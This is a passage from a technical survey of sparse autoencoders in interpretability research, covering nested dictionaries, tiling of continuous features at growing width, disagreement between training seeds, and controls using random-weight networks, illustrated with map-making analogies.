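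Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six SAE designs on image models. They linked latents that tend to fire together into hierarchies, then checked whether a general latent fires when its specific ones do, and how strongly. The nested designs had fewer cases like "short", where the general latent doesn't fire at all, but they still had a milder form of the problem, in which the general latent tended to fire more weakly when a specific one fired more strongly. Grandien and colleagues suggest that removing both forms may mean accepting less sparse SAEs. *C²R* (2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't use nesting. It attributes the problem to a sparsity penalty applied to each input separately, adds a term for consistency across inputs, and reports much less splitting and absorption with no loss of accuracy.

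### Does nesting find the scales or impose them?

A Matryoshka SAE automatically passes the test of matching contents, because every latent in its dictionary of 2,048 is also in its dictionary of 65,536. This overlap is no more evidence of accuracy than the agreement between USGS sheets traced from one another, since it would hold even if all the latents were useless.

The person training the SAE also chooses the scales. Peter and Søgaard found that with fixed sizes for the nested dictionaries, the latents' average activity falls in steps, with one plateau per dictionary. When they drew the sizes at random during training, the steps disappeared and activity was concentrated in the first latents. So the boundary at 2,048 latents is a training choice, much as the 1:100,000 map scale was a choice by USGS. Bussmann and colleagues found that random sizes worked about as well as fixed ones, and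 that the exact number of nested dictionaries wasn't critical. This is reassuring, because benefits that depended on particular boundaries would be suspect.

Imposing a hierarchy on latents doesn't guarantee that their meanings will run from general to specific. Grandien and colleagues tested one design that assigns every specific latent to a general one in advance. Its latents fired together as planned, but the specific ones were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. Even in the SAEs with nested dictionary sizes, the design closest to Bussmann and colleagues', parents were more general than their children little more often than expected by chance.

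There is also evidence that nesting can reveal structure that already exists. In a simulation with a known tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues' nested SAE recovered the tree, while an ordinary SAE left gaps in the general features. Grandien and colleagues found that about a third of the latents in an ordinary SAE formed sensible hierarchies. Nesting raises the loss when the SAE fails to group "short" with the other S-words, but the loss contains no information about spelling. Because of this, and because the probes don't depend on the nested SAE, the first-letter results are the best evidence from a language model.

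Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, using a variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary. The SAE put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under one general latent, apparently because captions use the word "pool" for them. Someone designing a hierarchy of images would not group them this way, and nothing in the nested loss favors it. The grouping is a poor map of the world, but it is probably accurate for CLIP, which is what the SAE maps.

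## Dictionary width without limit

With enough latents, a dictionary that has a separate latent for every data point can achieve the lowest possible standard loss. Minimizing this loss therefore doesn't lead to an ideal list of features, though Bricken and colleagues left open the possibility that a dictionary of unlimited size would return one.

### One latent per data point

In the two-neuron example, the wide dictionary's single latent has a smaller sparsity penalty than the narrow dictionary's two because the straight line to (4, 3) is shorter than the route along two sides of the rectangle. Whenever an SAE reconstructs a vector from two or more directions, a single latent pointing straight at the reconstruction would give the same error with less total activation. If there are always spare latents, these replacements end only when no data point uses more than one latent.

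Bach, Mairal and Ponce proved in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2008) that with an unlimited dictionary and a penalty on the sum of the activations, one optimal dictionary is a copy of the data. The penalty allows this because using more latents doesn't in itself increase it. One latent that fires at strength 1 on 100 data points adds 100 to the penalty, and so do 100 latents that fire once each at that strength. Bach and colleagues suggested also penalizing the square root of each latent's summed squared activations. This second penalty is 10 for the shared latent and 100 in total for the separate ones. In their simulations, adding it gave worse results than the usual method when the dictionary was small and the data very sparse.

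*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* refines the result. Data points on the same ray from $b$, the constant vector that the decoder adds, differ only in their distance from $b$, so one latent can represent them all by firing at different strengths. The dictionary therefore needs only one latent per ray, which can be far fewer than one per data point. When Dorrell trained 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, $b$ settled at the center and only four latents fired, one for each arm. The imaginary network with three colors and three shapes, all at fixed strength, has nine possible vectors, so a wide dictionary would use only nine latents.

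Whether another latent would help depends on the length of the residuals. Dorrell writes the sparsity penalty as $2\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. Suppose the dictionary leaves a residual of length $r$ on some data point, and we add a latent that points along the residual and fires there at a tiny strength $a$. The squared error falls by about $2ra$ and the penalty rises by $2\lambda a$, so the latent helps only if $r$ is larger than $\lambda$. If training can't improve a dictionary by small changes and no residual is longer than $\lambda$, no dictionary of any width has a lower loss. Data points within $\lambda$ of $b$ don't need a latent.

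Nobody is close to this limit. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion vectors, about 61,000 times the number of latents in their widest dictionary. The argument also assumes an ideal encoder that finds the best activations for every input. But it shows which way the loss pushes as dictionaries grow.

### Features on a circle

This matters most for continuous features, because they can put data on an unlimited number of rays. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1 around $b$, and a dictionary has $N$ latents pointing in evenly spaced directions, only one of which may fire at a time. For a point at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest direction, the reconstruction lies $\cos\theta$ from $b$ and $\sin\theta$ from the point. Neighboring directions are $2\pi/N$ apart, so a point midway between two of them is $\pi/N$ from each and has the largest squared error, $\sin^2(\pi/N)$.

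If two latents may fire, the two nearest ones can rebuild any point exactly, and more latents only reduce the activity this takes:

| Latents on the circle | Worst squared error, one active | Average squared error, one active | Average sum of activations, two active and no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The loss keeps improving with width, but there is still only one circle. The extra latents divide it into shorter arcs, which researchers call tiling, and represent no new feature. By Dorrell's test, too, another latent always helps, though by less and less. With $N$ latents, the longest residual when two neighbors are active at their best strengths is $\lambda/\cos(\pi/N)$, which is 8% above $\lambda$ for 8 latents and 2% above it for 16.

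In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, one latent at width 768 fires on weekdays in general. At width 49,152 there are separate latents for each day, along with a few that cover several days. The general latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions, as we would expect if a narrow dictionary merges similar latents. The single-day directions must also share a component, since directions spread evenly around a circle would average to zero. The splitting has a sensible place to stop for weekdays, because there are only seven, but not for years, temperatures or colors.

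The closest parallel in cartography to widening a dictionary without limit is the coastline paradox. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the measured length of a coast grows as the ruler gets shorter, and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot made this famous in 1967. By Mandelbrot's figures for the west coast of Britain, halving the ruler adds about 19% to the length. The number of latents a circle needs is like the number of rulers that fit along a shore, which can differ between two maps without either being wrong.

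Eight arcs of 45 degrees and sixteen arcs of 22.5 degrees both add up to one full turn, so the two dictionaries cover the same circle and differ only in how many entries they use. The measured length of Britain's coast, by contrast, changes with the length of the ruler. A feature that rippled through many dimensions might be more like the coast, and Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how SAEs would treat one.

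### Tiles that take the place of features

Tiling does more harm when it uses up latents that could have represented something else. In the general version of Michaud and colleagues' model, the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature falls in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$ when it is given $n$ latents. If $\alpha$ is large, frequency falls quickly with rank. If $\beta$ is small, tiling a feature reduces its loss slowly but continues to do so for a long time. In the best dictionary, each new latent goes wherever it lowers the loss most.

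If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. Their model assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space, though they acknowledge that absorption breaks the first assumption.

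To estimate $\beta$, they trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. When the points' distance from the center also varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension, pointing in opposite directions. This is their best evidence that real SAEs are safe, since real features usually vary in strength.

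The encoder probably explains the difference. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a flat boundary, which can cut a short arc off a circle. But if some points are four times as far out as others, a boundary that cuts a short arc off the outer points misses the inner ones. TopK's wedge-shaped regions avoid this problem. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU, so their reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

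Their estimate of $\alpha$ is weaker. They ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency fell as the rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. They took this to mean that $\alpha$ is 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so slopes this shallow would make $\alpha$ negative, which is on the harmless side. Latent frequencies are also an unreliable guide to $\alpha$, because tiling and absorption change how often latents fire.

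If latents tiled a feature very finely, neighboring latents would point in nearly the same direction. On a circle, evenly spaced neighbors reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 once there are 26 latents. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents were that close to a neighbor, and in the one SAE inspected, all those neighbors were dead. An SAE for the image network Inception v1 had many more near-identical pairs, though these may be duplicates. The results show little sign of very fine tiling in Gemma, but this check would miss a circle covered by a dozen latents.

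Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a continuous feature that dictionaries of three sizes tiled in very similar ways. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last line break. The count lies on a curve that takes up about six dimensions. Ten latents of a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that covers several layers at once, trace the curve. Each fires on a range of counts, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

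Gurnee and colleagues call these tiles canonical, suggest that the start of the line anchors them, and conclude that the pathology doesn't occur here. This is good evidence, but for only one feature. The network's imprecision may also help limit the tiling, since classifiers trained to read the count from the activations were typically off by about five characters. There was also some splitting of another kind, in which three latents covered roughly the 20th to 45th characters, one on lines of any width, one mainly on long lines and one mainly near the line's end.

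Other continuous features are less tidy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines five types of SAE on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs mixed latents that span a whole curve with latents for single stretches of it, and needed many more latents than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Ten latents of each kind could cover a century, which would take 100 latents if each stood for a single year. This takes far fewer latents than a list of data points would, which suggests that ordinary SAEs are still far from the limit.

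### A wide dictionary that beats the right answer

The loss can prefer the wrong dictionary even without continuous features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with two round clouds in 100 dimensions, where 1,000 random latents achieve a lower loss than the best possible two. Each latent points toward one of 1,000 points drawn from the clouds, so the dictionary is a list of sample data. Its loss is also lower on new data from the same clouds, so memorizing a small training set doesn't explain the result.

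This happens because almost all of this data is scatter. Each cloud's center is 2 units from the origin and its points spread out by 1 unit in every dimension, so the average squared length of a data point is 4 + 100 = 104. Two latents pointing at the two centers can account for at most 5 of that, 4 from the centers and 1 from the scatter along the same line. The correct answer leaves 95% of the data unexplained, so a dictionary that captures some of the scatter easily achieves a lower loss. In a real network, what looks like scatter may contain features that nobody has identified, so a dictionary that models it isn't necessarily wrong, but the loss doesn't distinguish those features from noise.

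### Why the uniqueness theorem gives a different answer

Peng and colleagues' theorem that the atomic features form a unique dictionary rests on different assumptions. Their dictionary may use up to K latents per text without penalty, whereas merging two active latents into one always reduces the standard penalty.

A fixed limit isn't enough, because a dictionary with one latent per training text would still have no error on those texts. The theorem rules out such a dictionary by requiring it to describe every possible text, including new combinations of features at new strengths.

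The theorem also assumes that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to canceling out. Any three directions in a plane have a combination that cancels exactly, so if K is 2 or more, the theorem can't apply to a dictionary with three or more tiles on a flat circle. It gives no reason to expect a unique list for continuous features. A network with both discrete and continuous features would probably have some latents that persist at every larger width and others that keep dividing.

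### A map as large as the empire

In Jorge Luis Borges's story *On Exactitude in Science* (1946), the cartographers of an empire make a full-size map that matches it point for point. Later generations find the map useless and leave it to the weather, but it is still accurate. It could mark every road with the same symbol, so anyone who had learned the legend could tell what was at any spot.

An SAE's dictionary is more like a map's legend than the map itself, and the latents active on one input are like the marks at one place. USGS's detailed maps mostly use the same symbols to show more objects, whereas a wider SAE adds symbols to the legend. With one latent per data point, the legend has as many symbols as there are places. Each symbol appears only once, so the map can distinguish any two places but can't show that both have a road.

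Makelov and colleagues describe a dictionary like this for sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Their sentences use 216 names, and either the giver or the receiver can be named first. A dictionary with a latent for each name as giver, each name as receiver and each order needs 434 latents. They built such dictionaries by averaging GPT-2's activations. When they swapped one latent for another, for example to change a name, GPT-2's prediction matched the intended one more than 80% of the time. A dictionary with a latent for every combination would need about 93,000. Each latent would identify its combination perfectly, but a researcher would have to replace the entire description of the sentence to change one name.

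## Dictionaries trained from different random starts

Two survey teams that map the same valley at the same scale, with the same instruments and rules, should produce maps that match within tolerance. The equivalent test for SAEs is to train two of the same width on the same activations, changing only the random seed.

### Two networks, two dictionaries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their one-layer transformer on the same text from a different seed, then trained a 4,096-latent SAE on each network. They couldn't compare decoder directions, because two separately trained networks don't share an activation space. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post about nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m, reports that an SAE transferred directly from one copy to another fails badly.

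Bricken and colleagues therefore compared when the latents fire. They gave both networks the same text and, for each latent in the first SAE, found the latent in the second whose activations correlated best with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the networks' neurons in the same way. The test slightly favors latents, since each had 4,096 possible partners and each neuron only 512, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

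Latents that fire together can still have quite different logit weights. In one pair, whose activations have a correlation of 0.98, both latents fire on "pone", short for the journal PLOS One in citations such as "pone.0082392". Both make the period that comes next more likely, but their logit weights over the whole vocabulary are negatively correlated. The weights for other tokens are mostly noise, because those tokens were never likely to follow. When Bricken and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next, latents that fired together mostly had similar effects.

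Half of the latents had a best correlation below 0.72. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the two SAEs might have split features differently, or that the two networks might have learned different features. Training both SAEs on the same network rules out the second explanation.

### One network, two seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs from different random starts on Pythia 160M, a language model from the research group EleutherAI. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and a TopK encoder, and took the output of the sixth layer's neurons as input. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

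The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first paired latents across dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latents P and Q are in one dictionary and R and S are in the other. P has a similarity of 0.9 with R and 0.8 with S, while Q has 0.85 with R and 0.1 with S. The algorithm pairs P with S and Q with R, for a total of 1.65. Pairing P with its closest match, R, would leave Q with S, for a total of 1.0.

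They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both runs matched it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. EleutherAI had reported 53% in an earlier blog post on the experiment, apparently using the same rule, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

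Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% (0.58 to the eighth power) would be missing from all eight. So some latents must recur in most runs, while others are close to unique.

The latents that fired most often tended to recur in every run, and the rarest tended to recur in none, with many exceptions in between. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and a language model given a description of it predicted with 87% accuracy which texts would activate it. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on single characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

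The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the width or the number of active latents, and rose when they trained for longer. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the sum of activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues used ReLU encoders and narrower dictionaries, which probably explains much of the gap between these figures and the 94% they found for GPT-2.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between dictionaries to the loss, which has many local minima. Training changes the weights in small steps until no small change reduces the loss, so different random starts lead to different final weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". By contrast, two detailed surveys of one valley should agree more closely than two coarse ones, because the permitted error covers less ground on a more detailed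 map.

### Ninety-six SAEs for one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of single latents in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. Only the starting weights differed between runs. They took one SAE as the reference and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The fraction of SAEs with a match is the latent's reappearance probability, so a latent matched in 38 of the 95 has a probability of 0.4.

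The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They give two slightly different sets of figures for this setting, with 8% or 10% of latents unstable and 45% or 52% stable.

According to language-model descriptions, unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor" or "Whit", while stable ones more often respond to phrases or meanings, such as "so as to" or words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

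Gerasimov and colleagues also deleted random groups of latents from the reconstruction, then measured how much variance the rest explained and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reduced reconstruction. Because unstable latents fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%), they deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, deleting unstable latents did little harm, while deleting stable ones did much more. The runs therefore differ mostly in latents that have little effect on the average token. However, a latent that matters on only a few tokens, such as the Supreme Court latent, would also hardly change this average.

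The encoder type made a large difference at the same width:

| Encoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum of activations | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity limits at once | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

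The ReLU SAE was the most reproducible and the least accurate. Raising the TopK limit from 32 active latents to 80 improved accuracy but increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. There is evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but the obvious remedy, allowing more active latents, makes instability worse.

At the same GPT-2 layer, the unstable share fell from 8% to 5% as the width grew from 16,384 to 65,536, and the stable share barely changed. But in a middle layer of Pythia 160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. So Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries agree less doesn't hold everywhere, at least by this measure.

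Combining latents from several runs can also produce a single, more reproducible dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. During training, some latents drifted toward directions that reappear less often, which suggests that these directions help reconstruction.

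### Two pairs of axes for one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to basis ambiguity, meaning that different sets of directions can describe the same region of activation space equally well. Suppose a farm is 4 km east and 3 km north of a church. Someone measuring along northeast and southeast axes would put it 4.95 km northeast and 0.71 km southeast. The two pairs of axes share no direction, but each pair can locate every point on the plane, and a formula converts one set of coordinates into the other.

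Latents can't have negative activations, so covering a whole plane takes at least three of them. One SAE might have latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each SAE can reconstruct any point on the plane exactly with at most two active latents. But the closest directions in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents match under the 0.7 rule.

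The GPT-2 results fit this picture in part. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the decoder directions of unstable latents effectively spread over about 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, and those of stable latents over about 80%. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognize one SAE's unstable latents by their directions did about equally well on another SAE. The unstable latents of different runs therefore occupy the same region of the space, even though the latents themselves differ. But that region spans at least about 450 dimensions, which is most of the space, so this is much weaker evidence than a shared plane would be.

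A simulation in 32 dimensions had 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, though the space they covered was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

A pure change of axes can't explain a figure as low as 0.25. If an SAE has four latents spread evenly around a plane, any direction in that plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.707 and counts as a match. If most of the 20 latents had stayed in the plane and spread out, nearly all would have reappeared, so many must have pointed partly out of the plane or bunched together. The SAEs also mostly missed the simulation's 20 true features, so they made different errors in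 roughly the same place rather than finding equally valid descriptions.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* applies a similar idea to curved concepts such as the circle of weekdays. An SAE can span or tile the circle in several equally good ways, so different seeds would give different but equally valid dictionaries. The paper offers this as an explanation of earlier findings but doesn't test it with different seeds. It shows that, for colors, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, researchers can find the latents that belong to one concept by checking which ones fire together and which rarely do, but not by comparing their decoder directions. Comparisons between seeds might therefore work better if they matched groups of latents instead of single directions.

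### More data, and a standard for agreement

Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used Paulo and Belrose's rule for shared latents to compare SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million tokens.

| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK encoder | Shared latents, ReLU encoder |
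|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens. The reconstructions were close to those of the reference SAE even at the smaller budgets, so two SAEs can be about equally accurate and share few latents. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matching latents have the same index in both SAEs. This suggests that the runs began from the same random weights, in which case the table may overstate how much SAEs trained from different seeds would agree.

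Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually have the same latents as one trained on all of it, if training finds the best dictionary and there is only one. Basis ambiguity puts the second condition in doubt. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased their training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then leveled off at about 8%.

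Others think the field has accepted such disagreement too readily. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. Their score pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one and averages the pairs' cosine similarities, ignoring signs, so identical dictionaries score 1. They want consistency partly because researchers who retrain an unstable SAE must interpret its latents again. They answer the objection that an SAE only has to be useful by arguing that a description is more useful if it stays the same from run to run.

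Song and colleagues' best TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents, had a consistency score of about 0.80. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners from another run, and the most common ones 0.96. Song and colleagues chose the settings for each encoder type that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is the result of careful tuning rather than a typical score.

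Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs rarely fired, which lowered the average consistency, but it isn't clear that this accounts for the whole difference between their result and the others.

Song and colleagues support their case with a uniqueness theorem. Under conditions like those of Peng and colleagues' theorem, two dictionaries that rebuild suitable data exactly with $k$ active latents must be the same, apart from order and scale. The data set in the theorem contains

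$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

vectors, where $d$ is the width. For their first simulation, with 16 latents and 3 active, this is 940,800. For SAEs like those of Gerasimov and colleagues, it is a number with more than 360 digits. Smaller data sets may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

Another of their simulations shows that two runs can disagree without either being wrong. They trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features. Each dictionary contained good matches for the true features, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the dictionaries scored only 0.77 against each other. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could represent the same feature, and the extra latents differed between runs.

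### Two grids or two surveys?

The comparison with survey teams works well for stable latents. About half of the GPT-2 latents reappear in at least 95% of runs, much as two competent teams would put the same crossroads in the same place. However, the runs shared their data, encoder type and sparsity limit, so they could also share errors, as teams using the same faulty instrument would. If the limit was too low, every run would probably contain much the same mixtures of features. Agreement between runs therefore rules out accidents of the starting weights but not errors from the shared setup. Gerasimov and colleagues also matched latents only by decoder direction, so a stable latent could have gaps in different places in different runs.

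Unstable latents could differ in three ways. They could be like two coordinate grids over one area, which look different but locate the same points. They could be like two surveys that put a farm in different places, so that at least one is wrong. Or they could be like two surveys that each had room for only some of the farms and included different ones. The reproducible subspaces don't show which is the case, because two surveys can cover exactly the same valley and still show different things in it.

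A direct test would add up the contributions of the active unstable latents on each token, separately for each SAE, and compare the two sums. If the sums agree token by token, the two sets of latents divide the same content differently, like two grids on one map. If both sums are large but different, the unstable latents capture different content. If one sum is near zero where the other is large, one SAE has either missed that content or represented it with stable latents. The studies above compared directions and the spaces they span, not these sums.

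Matching sums wouldn't show that every grid is equally good, because the activations may have preferred directions, as they did in the simulation with 20 features in a plane. In that simulation, Gerasimov and colleagues looked for the directions by taking inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired and subtracting the contributions of all the stable latents. Each remainder was close to a single true feature, and clustering the remainders recovered some of the 20. In a real network, tight clusters would mean that the activations have preferred directions and that a dictionary whose latents point between them is inaccurate. An even spread would mean that the choice of axes is free. The method relied on knowing how many features were in the plane, which nobody knows for GPT-2.

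Latents that respond to spelling are easier to check. If one SAE has a latent for words beginning with "Tor" and another doesn't, we can test whether some weighted sum of the second SAE's latents picks out those words just as well. If so, the second SAE has the same information along different directions; otherwise, the information is missing. The unstable GPT-2 latents suit this test because many of them respond to strings of letters, and a few lines of code can find every word that begins with "Tor".

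## Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights

An SAE can be trained on any activations and will return a dictionary, even if the network has learned nothing. If that dictionary looks much like the one from a trained network, the trained network's latents are little evidence of what it learned. Bricken and colleagues checked this in 2023 by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which keeps the values of the weights but destroys their arrangement, and then training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

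Many latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the period. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. This seems right for that model, but larger trained models have proved harder to tell apart from versions with random weights.

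### Trained and random networks with similar scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They first released the paper as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. They compared five versions of each model. A token's embedding is the vector that represents it before the first layer.

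| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Step 0 | Random, as they were before training | Random, as they were before training |
| Re-randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | As trained |
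| Noise control | As trained | New random noise each time a token appears |

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. From each SAE they picked 100 latents at random, and a language model wrote a description of each one. The language model then used the description to judge whether the latent had fired on marked tokens in pieces of text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

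In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The SAEs also explained a broadly similar share of the variance in the trained and random versions. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, which fits the 2023 result for a one-layer model.

The latents from the trained and random networks differed more than their scores did. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent fires on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaching, medical simulators and Asics shoes. In a re-randomized version, another fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Both latents fire on a token regardless of its meaning. By contrast, one latent in the trained model fires on "Development" in the names of economic development agencies, though the trained model also has single-token latents.

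Heap and colleagues measured this difference using entropy, which is 0 if all of a latent's activity falls on one token and about 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, while in the random ones it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy alone is weak evidence, since the noise control's entropy was consistently high, but only the trained models had latents that both fired on many different tokens and matched their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs miss what trained networks learn.

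### Structure from the text or from the architecture

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an untrained network might give an SAE something to find. The text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

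The sparse list $z$ is the same even though the directions have changed. Text is about as sparse as an input can be, because each position holds exactly one of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the largest model have 262,144 latents, enough for about five per token.

The other possibility is that random layers make activations sparser, whatever the input. Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data that had 512 features in 256 dimensions. An SAE could describe these data much more sparsely than it could describe random noise. After both had passed through a small random network, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network had added sparse structure to the noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in language models.

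The noise control kept all the trained layers but gave a token a different vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. So the latents seem to be describable only because each token has a consistent vector, whatever makes the activations sparse.

Unlike a phantom island on a chart, the "trainers" latent in the random-network dictionaries marks something real, a token in the text that the network passes from layer to layer. It would be a mistake to treat the latent as evidence of something the network had learned. The noise control is the closest equivalent to open sea, and its scores did show that there was nothing to describe.

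### Better controls

Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds separates trained networks from random ones more sharply. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings as for the trained one. The share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of matching thresholds, although the latents' descriptions could still score well. The collapse is a little surprising, because a latent for a common token ought to reappear in every run. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so different runs may have grouped the tokens differently.

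*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested a method that reads a network's own dimensions without training an SAE, using random-weight versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B as a control. Its detection scores averaged 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in the random ones. Of 175 features, none reached the cut-off of 0.75 in the random Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 did in the random Mistral. The paper attributes the detection that remains in random models to similarities between input embeddings, which random layers preserve. Heap and colleagues' first explanation is much the same.

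A network with entirely random weights is also a rather crude comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions of people in photographs. The paper recommends several milder controls, such as randomizing one block of layers, rotating a layer's activations at random, or using a partly trained network. These controls test different things. For example, a network that keeps its trained embeddings can show whether a property was already present before the first layer.

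### The network or its text

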